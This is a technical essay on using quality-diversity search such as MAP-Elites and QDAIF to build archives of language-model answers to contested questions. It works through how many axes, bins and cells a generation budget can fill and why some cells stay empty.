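# How many axes and bins an archive of answers to contested questions can support

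## Archives of answers: axes, bins and cells

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization methods that look for many good solutions to one problem, spread across properties the user cares about, whereas ordinary optimization looks for the single best solution. The methods were developed in evolutionary computation and robotics, where a typical task is to find the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. In the 2020s researchers began to apply them to text written by language models.

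A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and which the evidence does not settle. Quality-diversity search builds an archive of answers to such a question. It sorts the answers by properties such as their tone or the side they take, and keeps the best answer found so far for each combination of properties. The designer must decide how many properties to sort by and how finely to divide each one. With too few divisions, answers that a reader would want to compare replace one another. If there are too many, most stay empty, hold weak answers, or differ in ways that no rater can reliably detect.

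### Why collect many answers

One good reply is enough for a question with a settled answer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones, which are supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence or accepted by a sizable part of the population. They call the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, after the political scientists' term for the range of publicly acceptable ideas. A model that picks one answer from the window chooses for the reader, perhaps arbitrarily. Sorensen and colleagues describe models that present the whole window instead, and suggest that developers could collect reasonable responses and train a model to synthesize them. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) have since trained small models to give several perspectives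 in one reply, using data with at least five distinct perspectives on each social situation. An archive could supply similar sets of perspectives for questions where nobody has collected them.

Asking a model the same question many times is a poor way to get such a batch. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays on the same questions by five leading models. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human main arguments had no close match among the other human ones, compared with 3.4% for the models. Asking for varied essays helped, but a typical model still reached only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Roughly half of the arguments in these varied essays matched nothing the human writers said, but this is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, since each debate had only about five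 human contributors and a sixth person might have made those arguments.

Model answers also cluster around the same recommendations. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, found that 85.9% of the claims in model-written comments favored modifying the agency's rule, against 43.8% of those in human comments. Outright opposition accounted for 5.1% of model claims and 30.4% of human claims. The model-written comments came from one small model under a plain prompt, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models.

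An archive counters this bunching by reserving a place for answers that a model seldom writes unprompted, but a wider spread of answers does not necessarily represent people's views faithfully. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish between covering the range of views that people hold, following a particular perspective on request, and matching the share of people who hold each view. An archive can help with coverage, and a reader who wants one perspective can look it up. It cannot match shares, because a view that 2% of residents hold gets the same single place as a view that half of them hold. Its coverage also needs outside checking, because a full archive shows only that a model could write something under every label. Wu and Bodhwani warn that many different answers do not guarantee coverage of the positions that people support.

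### Dividing up the answers

Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A designer might want to sort the answers by stance, by the value given most weight and by tone. Each of these properties is an axis, also called a measure, a feature or a behaviour dimension in technical papers. The designer divides each axis into bins.

| Axis | Type | Bins | Number of bins |
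|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Ordinal | strongly oppose, weakly oppose, neutral, weakly support, strongly support | 5 |
| Value emphasis | Nominal | access, safety, livelihoods, environment, liberty, fairness | 6 |
| Tone | Nominal | measured, urgent, conciliatory, humorous | 4 |

A cell combines one bin from each axis, such as weak support, access and measured tone. The archive has 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 cells, so it can hold at most 120 answers. "Resolution" means either the number of cells in the archive or the number of bins on a single axis. The designer has a generation budget, which is the number of answers the system can generate and rate for this question. If the budget is 2,000, at least 1,880 of those answers will not be in the finished archive, because discarded answers count against the budget too.

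Stance is an ordinal axis because its labels have an order, while value emphasis and tone are nominal. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens coined these terms in the early 1940s, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his table of what each type of scale permits. A nominal scale shows only whether two things are the same, and an ordinal scale also shows which is greater. Distances first become meaningful on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using these types to guide statistical software, but an archive needs only the distinction between ordered and unordered labels.

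The difference between ordered and unordered axes matters as soon as the designer wants to change the number of bins. The designer can merge weak and strong support into a single bin for support, but a bin that combines safety with liberty means very little. Order also gives errors a size. Reading weak support as strong support misses by one level, and reading it as strong opposition misses by three, whereas a mistake about tone has no size. Order doesn't establish the distance between levels, however, so the step from neutral to weak support may not equal the step from weak to strong support. Nor does averaging a fierce opponent with a fierce supporter produce a neutral citizen.

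Not every question has an order of stances. Kim and colleagues used a five-level scale from strong opposition to strong support, but only for the 97 debates that had two clear sides; the other 98 were open-ended. *DOCKET* assigns comments the directions modify, oppose, support, inform and exempt, which cannot all be ranked from opposition to support. A request for an exemption is not clearly more or less supportive than a request for changes. The question of car-free streets suits an ordinal axis because it is close to yes or no.

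Unordered labels are common for the other properties. *DOCKET* sorts reasoning into six argument types (procedural, technical, economic, legal, experiential and normative), and in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) a language model labels the tone of each story as humorous, somber or neutral. Such labels force the rater to choose one when several apply. For example, if an answer about car-free streets appeals to both safety and fairness, the rater has to name the dominant value.

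### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced MAP-Elites, the search algorithm that fills such a grid. *DEI* (2026), which evolves small programs that compete for a shared memory, still treats it as the canonical quality-diversity method. An introductory chapter by Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explains that this kind of search, unlike older methods, tries to fill the whole space, including regions that contain no peak of quality. For example, the archive keeps the best humorous case against car-free streets on environmental grounds even if it is a mediocre piece of writing.

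The search begins with a first batch of, say, 100 answers written from a plain prompt. A judge, which is a language model instructed to rate answers, scores each one for quality and assigns it a bin on every axis. The program puts each answer in its cell and, if two answers share a cell, keeps the better one. Then it repeats four steps until the budget runs out.

1. Pick a stored answer at random, with the same chance for every filled cell.
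2. Vary it. For a robot this means random changes to the design; for text, a language model writes a new answer with the old one as its starting point.
3. Have the judge rate the new answer's quality and its position on each axis.
4. Put the new answer in the matching cell if that cell is empty. If it already holds an answer, keep the better of the two and discard the other.

The answer stored in a cell is its elite. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses the algorithm to evolve training problems for language models, specifies that a new candidate replaces the elite only if it scores strictly higher.

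Suppose that the search on car-free streets produces the following (invented) answer.

> The city should close more streets to cars, provided that each one keeps a lane for vans carrying people who cannot walk far.

The judge places the answer in the cell for weak support, access and measured tone, and rates it 6 out of 10. The cell is empty, so the answer becomes its elite. Several hundred answers later, the program happens to pick an urgent plea for car-free streets from another cell, and the model turns it into the following answer.

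> Car-free streets would help most residents but strand a few. They should open one district at a time, and only once disabled drivers have working permits.

The judge puts the second answer in the same three bins and scores it 8. The second answer permanently replaces the first, although a score of 6 might have beaten the elites in dozens of other cells. If the judge had found the second answer conciliatory, the archive could have kept both.

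The displacing answer came from a parent in a different cell, and Mouret and Clune count this exchange between cells among the main advantages of the method over a separate search for each cell. In their experiment with neural networks on a simple visual task, most elites descended from parents nearby on the map, but full lineages covered long distances across it. An experiment on neural networks cannot show whether a good argument for one side makes a useful ancestor for an argument on the other.

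Coverage and the QD score describe the state of an archive. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines coverage as the share of cells that hold an answer. Mouret and Clune leave out cells that no solution could occupy, so their figure can be higher. The QD score is the sum of the elites' quality scores. The first answer about car-free streets filled one more cell and added 6 points to the QD score, while the second added 2 points and left coverage unchanged.

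Archives with different coverage and average quality can have the same QD score. An archive with 90 elites averaging 6 and one with 60 elites averaging 9 both score 540, though the first covers 75% of the 120 cells and the second 50%. QD scores are even harder to compare across resolutions. When the same 2,000 answers are sorted into a finer grid that splits every cell into the same number of smaller ones, each old elite is still the best in its smaller cell, and some answers that scored lower may become elites in other cells. As long as quality scores are not negative, the QD score can then only rise or stay level, while coverage can only fall or stay level. A higher QD score in a finer grid is therefore not evidence that any answer improved.

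### A model that writes and a model that rates

The published system closest to an archive of contested answers is QDAIF, introduced in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023). Earlier quality-diversity systems needed a hand-written formula for quality and for every axis, which is feasible for a robot's weight but very hard for a story's mood. QDAIF replaces these formulas with plain-language questions put to a language model.

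The experiment closest to a contested question uses opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods, and its archive has one axis, sentiment. Bradley and colleagues divided this axis into 20 bins, which are narrower towards the ends. The search starts from three hand-picked examples that span positive, neutral and negative views. The program then copies stored texts into a prompt, and a language model continues it with a similar new text. A second model rates each text. In response to one prompt, it answers yes or no to whether the text is a good opinion piece on the topic, and the probabilities of the two answers determine the quality score. In response to another, it answers whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and those probabilities determine the text's position on the axis.

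Their other experiments sort stories about a spy and a politician by genre and by ending, and poems by two nominal axes with five genres and five tones. GPT-4 writes and rates the poems, and in one variant the prompt names a target genre and tone. Robot designers can't target a cell this way, because nobody knows in advance which cell a design will end up in. A poem can still end up outside its target cell, because the rating determines where it goes.

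This early work used models several generations behind those of late 2026, and vegetables are not a very contentious subject. Sentiment is also only a proxy for stance. A resident can oppose car-free streets cheerfully or support them while despairing at the traffic, and an axis based on sentiment would misplace both answers.

Much later work keeps the cells but changes what fills them or how they are filled. Guo and colleagues evolve prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers given to a model before its task to steer it. They report 46.4% higher coverage and a 41.4% higher QD score than QDAIF on coding and creative-writing tests. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) is closer to contested questions. It sorts debating strategies into categories and improves them through tournaments in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *EliteReplay* (2026)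 applies quality-diversity search to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Other systems do not use a grid. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) searches for well-reasoned recommendations, such as which company to acquire and why. A judge compares each new entry with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. The entry gets in if the judge finds it novel or, failing that, if it beats its closest neighbour in a blind comparison. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) keeps a record of the viewpoints that earlier answers have covered and prompts the model for one that is missing. Neither system requires anyone to choose bins, but resolution then depends on what the model judges to be new, which is harder to inspect than a list of bins. A grid also shows its empty cells, so a reader can see which kinds of answer the search failed to find.

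### What limits the resolution

No published experiment varies the number of axes or bins in an archive of answers to contested questions, so the evidence has to come from related work on opinion and story writing, robotics, optimization benchmarks and measurement. It bears on three limits: the generation budget, the competition between answers and the accuracy of the judge.

The number of answers limits how many cells an archive can support. If 2,000 answers were spread evenly over 120 cells, each cell would get about 17. Using ten stance levels rather than five would halve that figure, and adding a fourth axis with five bins instead would reduce it to about 3. Real answers do not spread evenly, so some cells will get far fewer. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model designs what a learning agent observes and what earns it a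 reward. With 30 candidates per run, the search typically filled 15 to 20 cells of a two-axis grid. The paper reports that even this sparse archive served its purpose, which was to keep the search from refining a single design over and over, but a reader who wants a good answer in every cell needs a fuller archive.

The need for competition also limits how many cells an archive can support, as those 30 candidates illustrate. If 15 to 20 of them survived, each elite had beaten at most one rival on average. A cell that receives only one candidate keeps it without testing it against any other. Larger cells bring more rivals together and so raise the selection pressure, which is how strongly the search favours better answers, both in the contest for a cell and in the choice of parents. But larger cells also force answers that a reader would like to see side by side to compete for one place.

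A larger budget eases the shortage of answers and rivals, but it does not make the judge more accurate. If the judge cannot reliably tell weak support from strong support, it sorts answers between those bins partly by chance. A misplaced answer may leave its proper cell empty and replace a sound elite in another. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) tried QDAIF on images, with axes such as level of detail and style, and found the ratings neither nuanced nor consistent enough to guide the search. The raters were GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL, both well behind current models, and they were rating images rather than arguments, so the result is little evidence of how finely a judge of late 2026 can grade a stance. Better judges should allow finer bins, up to the point where careful human readers disagree about whether an answer is neutral or mildly in favour.

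## How many cells a generation budget can fill

The number of cells in a grid, k, is the product of the numbers of bins on its axes, which is 120 for the car-free streets archive. Going from 5 stance levels to 20 multiplies k by four, to 480. Adding an axis multiplies k by the number of bins on that axis, so a fourth axis with 5 bins (reading level, say) gives 600 cells. Both changes together give 2,400. Even a sixth stance level adds 24 cells, one for every combination of value and tone. *EvoPref* (2026), whose archive stores variants of a language model rather than answers, divides each of three axes into ten bins and so has 1,000 cells, of which 100 to 300 are typically filled.

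### If answers arrived evenly

Suppose that every new answer is equally likely to land in any of the k cells, wherever the earlier ones landed. It misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/k, and N answers all miss that cell with probability (1 − 1/k)^N. The expected coverage after N answers is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/k)^N.

Except in very small archives, this is close to 1 − e^(−N/k), so coverage depends almost entirely on N/k, the ratio of answers to cells. Generating as many answers as there are cells fills 63% of the archive, three times as many fills 95%, and five times as many fills 99%.

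Filling every last cell is the coupon collector's problem, named after a collector who keeps buying packets until the set of cards is complete. When j cells are still empty, the next answer fills one of them with probability j/k, so the average wait is k/j answers. Adding up the waits from the first cell to the last gives

k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k),

which is k times the k-th harmonic number. For 120 cells the sum in brackets is 5.37, and the total is about 644 answers. More than half of them go on the last ten cells, and the very last cell takes 120 on average.

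| Design | Cells | Expected coverage after 2,000 answers | Average answers needed to fill every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stances, 6 values, 4 tones | 120 | over 99.9% | 644 |
| 20 stances instead of 5 | 480 | 98.5% | 3,241 |
| Fourth axis with 5 bins | 600 | 96.4% | 4,185 |
| Both changes | 2,400 | 56.5% | about 20,000 |

By this arithmetic, 2,000 answers would be enough for either change, but not both. However, it assumes that answers arrive evenly across the cells, which is much too optimistic.

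### How unevenly answers arrive

Small probabilities multiply across axes, just as bins do. If 5% of answers strongly oppose car-free streets, a fifth of those appeal mainly to liberty, and a tenth of those are humorous, then the cell for humorous, liberty-minded, strong opposition gets one answer in 1,000. Filling that one cell takes 1,000 answers on average, more than the 644 it would take to fill the entire archive if every cell were equally likely. After 2,000 answers, there is still a 13.5% chance that the cell is empty. A designer who wants to be 95% sure of filling it must have almost 3,000 answers written and rated.

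When answers are drawn independently, expected coverage is highest if every cell is equally likely to receive each answer. Moving probability from a rare cell to a common one lowers the rare cell's chance of being filled by more than it raises the common cell's, because the common cell was probably going to fill anyway. The loss of coverage depends on how many answers the budget allows per cell. Suppose a fifth of the cells receive four fifths of the answers. With 2,000 answers, the 120-cell archive still reaches almost 99% coverage, but the 2,400-cell archive drops from 56.5% to 34%.

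*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett showing that model-written answers bunch together on standardized creativity tasks, as they do in essays. Guo and colleagues gave every method 500 evaluations and reported coverage for a known number of cells, so their experiments allow a more direct test. The third and fifth columns of the table below use the formula in reverse to find how many evenly spread answers would have produced the same coverage.

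| Method | Coverage, 512 writing cells | Equivalent even answers | Coverage, 1,024 code cells | Equivalent even answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even arrival (formula) | 62% | 500 | 39% | 500 |
| Sampling straight from the model | 26% | 154 | 19% | 216 |
| QDAIF | 37% | 236 | 28% | 336 |
| Evolved prompt embeddings | 52% | 375 | 41% | 540 |

The 500 stories from ordinary sampling covered about as many cells as 154 evenly spread stories would have. Quality-diversity search made up part of this shortfall. Some of the shortfall probably comes from cells that no budget would fill, but coverage figures alone are not enough to distinguish these from cells that are rarely filled.

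The last method did slightly better on code than independent, evenly spread answers would, which is possible because it steers new texts towards underexplored regions instead of leaving their position to chance. Guo and colleagues say that each of these targeted mutations takes nine additional model calls and that they used them 35% of the time, which comes to roughly 1,575 extra calls over 500 steps. But their table of model calls lists 590 in all. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and if the higher one is right, the method had a much larger budget than its rivals.

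Answers arrive unevenly even in tiny archives. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4 rewrote poems 200 times for a grid of 25 cells. Even arrival would fill that grid in about 95 attempts, yet some cells, including ones for limericks, stayed empty. An experiment with sorting programs had only nine cells, which even arrival would fill in about 25 attempts, but 100 programs filled six. The other three were for programs labeled "highly optimized", and none of the 100 received that label. When the poem prompt named a randomly chosen genre and tone, the runs easily covered all 25 cells. Naming the target cell in the prompt makes arrival more even, and it should also work for stance and tone, as long as the model can write the kind of answer requested.

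Using several different models also fills more cells. *DEI* compared one model with teams of four at an equal number of calls, about 250 per round. The single model filled 63.0% of the cells, four copies of one model filled 59.0%, and four different models filled 80.6%. Under the even-arrival formula, going from 63.0% to 80.6% with a single model would take about 65% more answers. These results are for battling programs, and the gain may not be the same size for arguments, but mixing models plausibly helps there too because models from different developers have different habits.

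### Why the last cells are slow to reach

The calculation so far treats answers as independent draws, but MAP-Elites makes each new answer from a stored one. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) calculated how this affects the time needed to fill an archive. Their solutions are strings of n zeros and ones, sorted by the number of ones into n + 1 cells along a single axis. Each step copies a randomly chosen stored string and flips each digit with a small probability proportional to 1/n.

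The expected time to fill every cell provably grows no faster than n² log n, where n is roughly the number of cells, whatever the quality function. It grows at that rate when quality is the number of ones in a bit string. If each new answer were equally likely to land in any cell, the time would grow as n log n. Evolving new answers from stored ones can therefore take about n times as long.

In the proof, the factor comes from the wait to fill each new cell. A random first string has about as many ones as zeros, so it lands near the middle of the axis and the search has to work outwards. To reach the next empty cell in the direction of fewer ones, the search must pick the outermost elite as the parent, which has a chance of roughly one in n in a mostly full archive. The mutation must then turn a one into a zero, which has a chance of about i/n when i ones are left. The wait for that step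 is therefore about n × n/i, and summing over i gives n² times a harmonic number.

In this setting, widening the cells so that each spans two counts of ones raises the expected time to the order of n³. Each cell keeps only its best string, the one with the most ones. That string is also the furthest from the neighbouring cell with fewer ones, so a mutation has to turn two ones into zeros at once to reach that cell. A coarser grid fills faster only if the variation step is large enough to cross its cells.

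*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) studies MAP-Elites on the problem of choosing sets that together cover all of m elements while keeping their total weight low. The archive has m + 1 cells, one for each possible number of elements covered. The paper bounds the time MAP-Elites needs to find a good collection that covers all m elements, not the time it needs to fill the archive. If the number of sets and their weights are fixed, this bound also grows roughly with the square of the number of cells.

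None of this predicts a number of answers for text, because a language model can turn a furious attack on car-free streets into a warm defence in one rewrite, and a small mutation of a bit string can't make so large a change. But the point about choosing parents still applies. With uniform selection, each elite is chosen less often as the archive fills, including the few from which a missing cell is easy to reach.

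*EliteReplay* tried to avoid this problem by giving priority to approaches the archive did not yet contain. For each of 1,000 database questions, a small model first wrote eight queries, then eight more in each of eight rounds. In those rounds, the program named a target approach in the prompt. Filling each new cell still took steadily more queries.

| Stage | New answers | New cells filled | Answers per new cell |
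|---|---|---|---|
| First samples | 8,000 | 1,132 | 7 |
| Rounds 1–2 | 16,000 | 612 | 26 |
| Rounds 3–4 | 16,000 | 381 | 42 |
| Rounds 5–8 | 32,000 | 583 | 55 |

Some slowing is inevitable however the answers arrive, because fewer empty cells remain. Also, 47% of the 72,000 queries failed to return the right result and could not enter the archive. An archive of opinions has no test for correctness, but refusals and off-topic answers use up its budget in the same way. Targeted search still produced more variety than plain sampling. Two stored solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time with targeted search, against 45.5% with plain sampling over the same number of attempts.

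### Published run sizes

Builders of text archives have chosen very different ratios of answers to cells.

| Source | What the archive holds | Cells | Answers per archive | Answers per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | Opinions on plant-based food | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | Stories, by genre and ending | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
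| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | Poems | 25 | 200 | 8 |
| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | Sorting programs | 9 | 100 | 11 |
| Guo and colleagues | Stories | 512 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | Python programs | 1,024 | 500 | 0.5 |
| *EliteReplay* | Database queries | 2.7 filled, on average | 72 | 27 per filled cell |
| *DEI* | Competing programs | not stated | about 250 per round | unknown |
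| Ishida and colleagues | Recommendations | no fixed cells | 1,000 | not applicable |

The figure of 5,000 for the two-axis story archive comes from the appendix of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. The main text gives 2,000 for every opinion and story experiment, which would mean 20 answers per cell. Even with the larger figure, and with the resolution halved to 10 bins per axis, the two-axis archive had only 50 answers per cell, half as many as the one-axis runs. With 20 bins on both axes, the grid would have had 400 cells, and 50 answers per cell would have required 20,000 stories.

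At the other extreme, 500 programs can fill at most 49% of 1,024 cells, even if each lands in a different cell. So low a ratio can be reasonable for comparing search methods, because a half-empty archive leaves room for their coverage to differ, but it is a poor choice for a reader who wants to look up a particular kind of answer. The opinion archive, with 100 answers per cell, is the closest published precedent for a contested question, but it is also the only one of these archives with a single axis.

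### What each answer costs

Each answer takes one model call to write and more to judge. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* uses one prompt for quality and another for each axis in its opinion and story experiments, so an opinion needs two judge calls and a story sorted by genre and ending needs three. An answer about car-free streets, with three axes, would need four judge calls. Including the call that writes the answer, the total would be five calls per answer, or 10,000 for 2,000 answers. Asking for all the labels in one prompt reduces the number of calls. The sorting-program experiment used one prompt for quality and another that returned both labels, and the same arrangement would reduce the car-free streets archive to three calls per answer.

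Rating each answer more than once pushes the number of calls back up. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) points out that a judge's scores are inherently random and vary between calls. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4's quality scores for the same poem moved by no more than one point out of ten, but one point is enough to decide between two closely rated answers competing for a cell. Guo and colleagues keep three evaluations for each archive entry, compare entries by the median and periodically re-evaluate a tenth of the elites. Asking all four questions about an answer three times would take 13 calls instead of five.

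Some answers need fewer model calls than others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* divides a fixed number of ratings among items according to how much each item's scores vary, to keep the largest error small. Ishida and colleagues use two judge calls for a novel recommendation, one to score it and one to check its novelty, and add a third only when it has to beat a stored rival. *EliteReplay* calls its labelling model only after a database check shows that an answer is correct, which avoids almost half of the labelling calls. A designer of an opinion archive could likewise reject off-topic answers with one cheap call and save repeated ratings for answers that are about to displace an elite.

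Guo and colleagues put the cost of 500 evaluations on programming problems at $7.80 for plain sampling and $10.54 for QDAIF, or about two cents per answer. They used GPT-4 prices that are long out of date, so the number of calls is a better guide than the dollar amount. They also had automatic tests to measure the quality of programs, and no such tests exist for arguments. Using human raters instead is unrealistic at this scale. At the $5 per judgment quoted in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, scoring 2,000 answers once for quality alone would cost $10,000 per question.

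Every question needs its own generation budget, because an answer about car-free streets cannot fill a cell in an archive about rent control. The 72,000 queries in *EliteReplay* would provide only 72 per question for 1,000 questions. At one query per answer, they would give 36 questions 2,000 answers each. A collection of 100 questions, about as many as the two-sided debates that Kim and colleagues studied, would need 200,000 answers at that rate, or a million calls at five calls per answer.

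### From a budget to a cell count

The number of answers available for one archive, N, is the total number of calls divided by the number of questions and by the calls per answer. The number of cells the budget can fill is N, reduced to allow for answers arriving unevenly across cells, divided by the number of answers per cell that the target coverage requires. For 95% coverage, that is about 3 answers per cell.

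The discount is the least certain step. In the writing experiments of Guo and colleagues, QDAIF's answers filled as many cells as about half that number of evenly spread answers would, and answers sampled straight from the model filled as many as about a third would. Those shares come from archives that were 37% and 26% full. The last cells to fill are the ones that answers rarely land in, so the true shares would be lower at 95% coverage, and the two right-hand columns below are optimistic even after the discount.

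| Answers per question | Most cells at 95% coverage, even arrival | If answers count for half | If answers count for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 33 | 22 |
| 500 | 167 | 83 | 56 |
| 2,000 | about 670 | about 330 | about 220 |
| 10,000 | about 3,300 | about 1,700 | about 1,100 |

A budget of a million calls for 100 questions gives each question 2,000 answers at five calls per answer. If those answers count for half, the archive can have about 330 cells. With six values and four tones, that allows at most 13 stance levels, for 312 cells. The version with 20 stance levels and the one with a fourth axis are both too large. If the judge answers all four of its questions three times, each answer takes 13 calls and the budget falls to 769 answers per question. The archive can then have about 128 cells, just enough for the original grid of 120, with an average of six answers per cell.

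## Why cells stay empty

Even a grid that fits its budget can have gaps. An empty cell has at least one of four causes:

- The search generated too few answers.
- The generator, which is the model that writes the answers, rarely writes that kind.
- The combination of labels makes no sense.
- The judge never assigns one of the labels.

Two of these causes are familiar to statisticians who build artificial populations from samples of real people. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) distinguishes random zeros from structural zeros. A random zero is a combination of characteristics that could have appeared in the data but didn't. A structural zero is an impossible combination, such as a three-year-old at secondary school. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) makes the same distinction but calls the possible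 combinations sampling zeros. A good artificial population includes some of the possible combinations missing from the sample, but no impossible ones. The same goal applies to an archive, but its generator and its judge can each leave more cells empty.

### Telling the causes apart

The easiest explanation to check for an empty cell is that the budget was too small. Suppose that none of 2,000 answers about car-free streets landed in a certain cell. If each answer had a 0.15% chance or more of landing there, this would happen at most 5% of the time. An even share for one of 120 cells is 0.83%, so something other than the budget is keeping answers out. After 200 answers, the same reasoning rules out only chances above about 1.5%. An even share is below that, so the cell may be empty because there were too few answers.

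The next step is to test the judge, because every later step relies on it. The designer finds or writes roughly ten answers that two human readers place in the empty cell, then has the judge label them without showing it the readers' placements. If the judge puts them all elsewhere, a larger budget is unlikely to help. If nobody can find or write an answer that both readers place in the cell, the combination probably makes no sense.

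Finally, the designer names the cell in the prompt and generates perhaps 20 more answers. If some land in the cell, the generator can write such answers but seldom does so unasked. If none do, even though the judge labelled the human examples correctly, another model is worth trying.

| Cause | More answers from the same prompt | Naming the cell in the prompt | Human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
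| Too few answers | Fill the cell | Fills it sooner | Judge labels them correctly |
| Generator rarely writes them | Seldom fill it | Usually fills it, perhaps with another model | Judge labels them correctly |
| Combination makes no sense | Do not fill it | Produces answers that drop or contradict a label | Nobody can supply convincing ones |
| Judge never assigns the label | Do not fill it | Produces answers that readers accept and the judge files elsewhere | Judge mislabels them |

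The first two rows differ only in degree, because a large enough budget eventually fills any cell the generator can reach. In practice, the budget is the cause if dividing it evenly among the cells gives each one fewer than about three answers.

### Three gaps from 2023

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports three sets of gaps, all from 2023 models, and the test identifies the cause of only one. In runs from October 2023, the limericks missing from the poetry archive appeared once the prompt named a genre and tone, with the same version of GPT-4 and the same budget. The judge could therefore recognize a limerick, and the gap arose because the generator tended not to write limericks unless the prompt named the genre. In April 2023, with an older version of GPT-4, naming the target did not fill every cell.

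Some of the judge's labels were also doubtful. GPT-4 labelled several poems as hymns, although the prompt had asked for limericks and the poems had a limerick's five-line verses. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the religious imagery and the number of verses led to the hymn label.

GPT-4 labelled none of the sorting programs "highly optimized", and the reason is harder to identify. Plain sampling and quality-diversity search left the same three of the nine cells empty. Bradley and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which they say tends to write readable code. But they describe no test of the judge on programs that experts would call highly optimized, so the cells could equally be empty because the judge never uses that label. The labels also overlap, since a program can be both "easy to read" and "highly optimized", which are opposite ends of the axis.

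Counting cells also hid a difference between the two methods. Of the 100 programs from quality-diversity search, 53 used something other than bubble sort, a simple and slow sorting algorithm, compared with 5 of the 100 from plain sampling. The type of algorithm was not an axis, so this variety did not increase coverage.

The third gap appeared in stories sorted along 20 bins from poetic to formal. Many bins at the poetic end stayed empty, and the stories that did land there scored poorly. The QD score was 12.7 out of a possible 20. An archive that sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero filled all its bins and scored 19.6, so the budget is an unlikely cause. Bradley and colleagues suspect the generator, perhaps because its example stories were not very poetic. A judge that rarely rated prose as poetic could have left the same gaps. Each axis also had only one run.

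### How much of the human range models reach

Models have improved a lot since 2023, but they still leave out many arguments that people make. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7. For each New York Times debate, they asked each model to write as many essays as there were human contributors, all in one reply and as different as possible. Another model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether pairs of arguments substantially overlapped. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of the pairs they checked.

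| Essays compared with the human ones | Distinct human main arguments recovered |
|---|---|
| One model at a time | 50% (Claude) to 55% (Gemini) |
| All five models pooled | 73.9% |
| Pooled, arguments that several people made | 98.1% |
| Pooled, arguments that one person made | 67.8% |
| Pooled, two-sided debates | 79.0% |
| Pooled, open-ended debates | 69.7% |
| Pooled, 61 longer forums in the *Boston Review* | 63.1% |

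In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, four of the five models found the argument that hand washing saves lives. Only one found a contributor's argument that religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred.

Part of the shortfall comes from the small number of essays. Each model wrote only about five per debate, and the pool had five times as many, so pooling would have raised recovery even if the models were identical. But the models also tend to miss the same arguments. On average, 2.45 of the five models recovered a given human argument. If every argument had been equally easy to find and the models had missed them independently, the pool would have recovered about 97%. It recovered only 73.9% because some arguments are hard for all the models to find.

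These figures do not predict the coverage of an archive, because a cell is much broader than a main argument. Two essays can make different arguments with the same stance, value emphasis and tone. Asking for variety worked fairly well on stance alone. In two-sided debates, 49.6% of the varied essays supported the proposal, compared with 49.7% of human essays. Fewer of the varied essays took a strong position on either side (66.4%, compared with 76.1% of human essays), so cells for strong stances would still fill, but more slowly.

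An unusual argument can also disappear after the generator has written it. Kim and colleagues had six automatic evaluators compare essays that had a unique main argument with essays whose main argument also appeared in others. All six favoured the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates, although one preference was not statistically significant. An archive with a similar judge would tend to replace an unusual argument with a familiar one when both landed in the same cell.

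### Naming the target and mixing models

When the generator's habits leave a cell empty, the easiest remedy is to name that cell in the prompt. Asking for variety in general is much less effective. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 opinion questions and measured how much the resulting opinions differed in meaning. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives made a negligible difference, as did raising the temperature, which controls randomness. Giving the model a one-sentence role, such as an elementary school teacher, helped about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple alternatives. Adding age, race and other personal details to the role did not reliably widen the range further, and narrowed it on some models.

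The way answers are produced also affects which opinions appear. Yao compared interviews, in which a model answers follow-up questions, with group discussions among five simulated people. After allowing for sampling noise, about half the types of opinion found in each format were missing from the other. A designer could therefore name the cell, vary the role from call to call, and use more than one kind of conversation. Yao measured the spread of opinions, not the number of filled cells, so the benefit for an archive is an inference.

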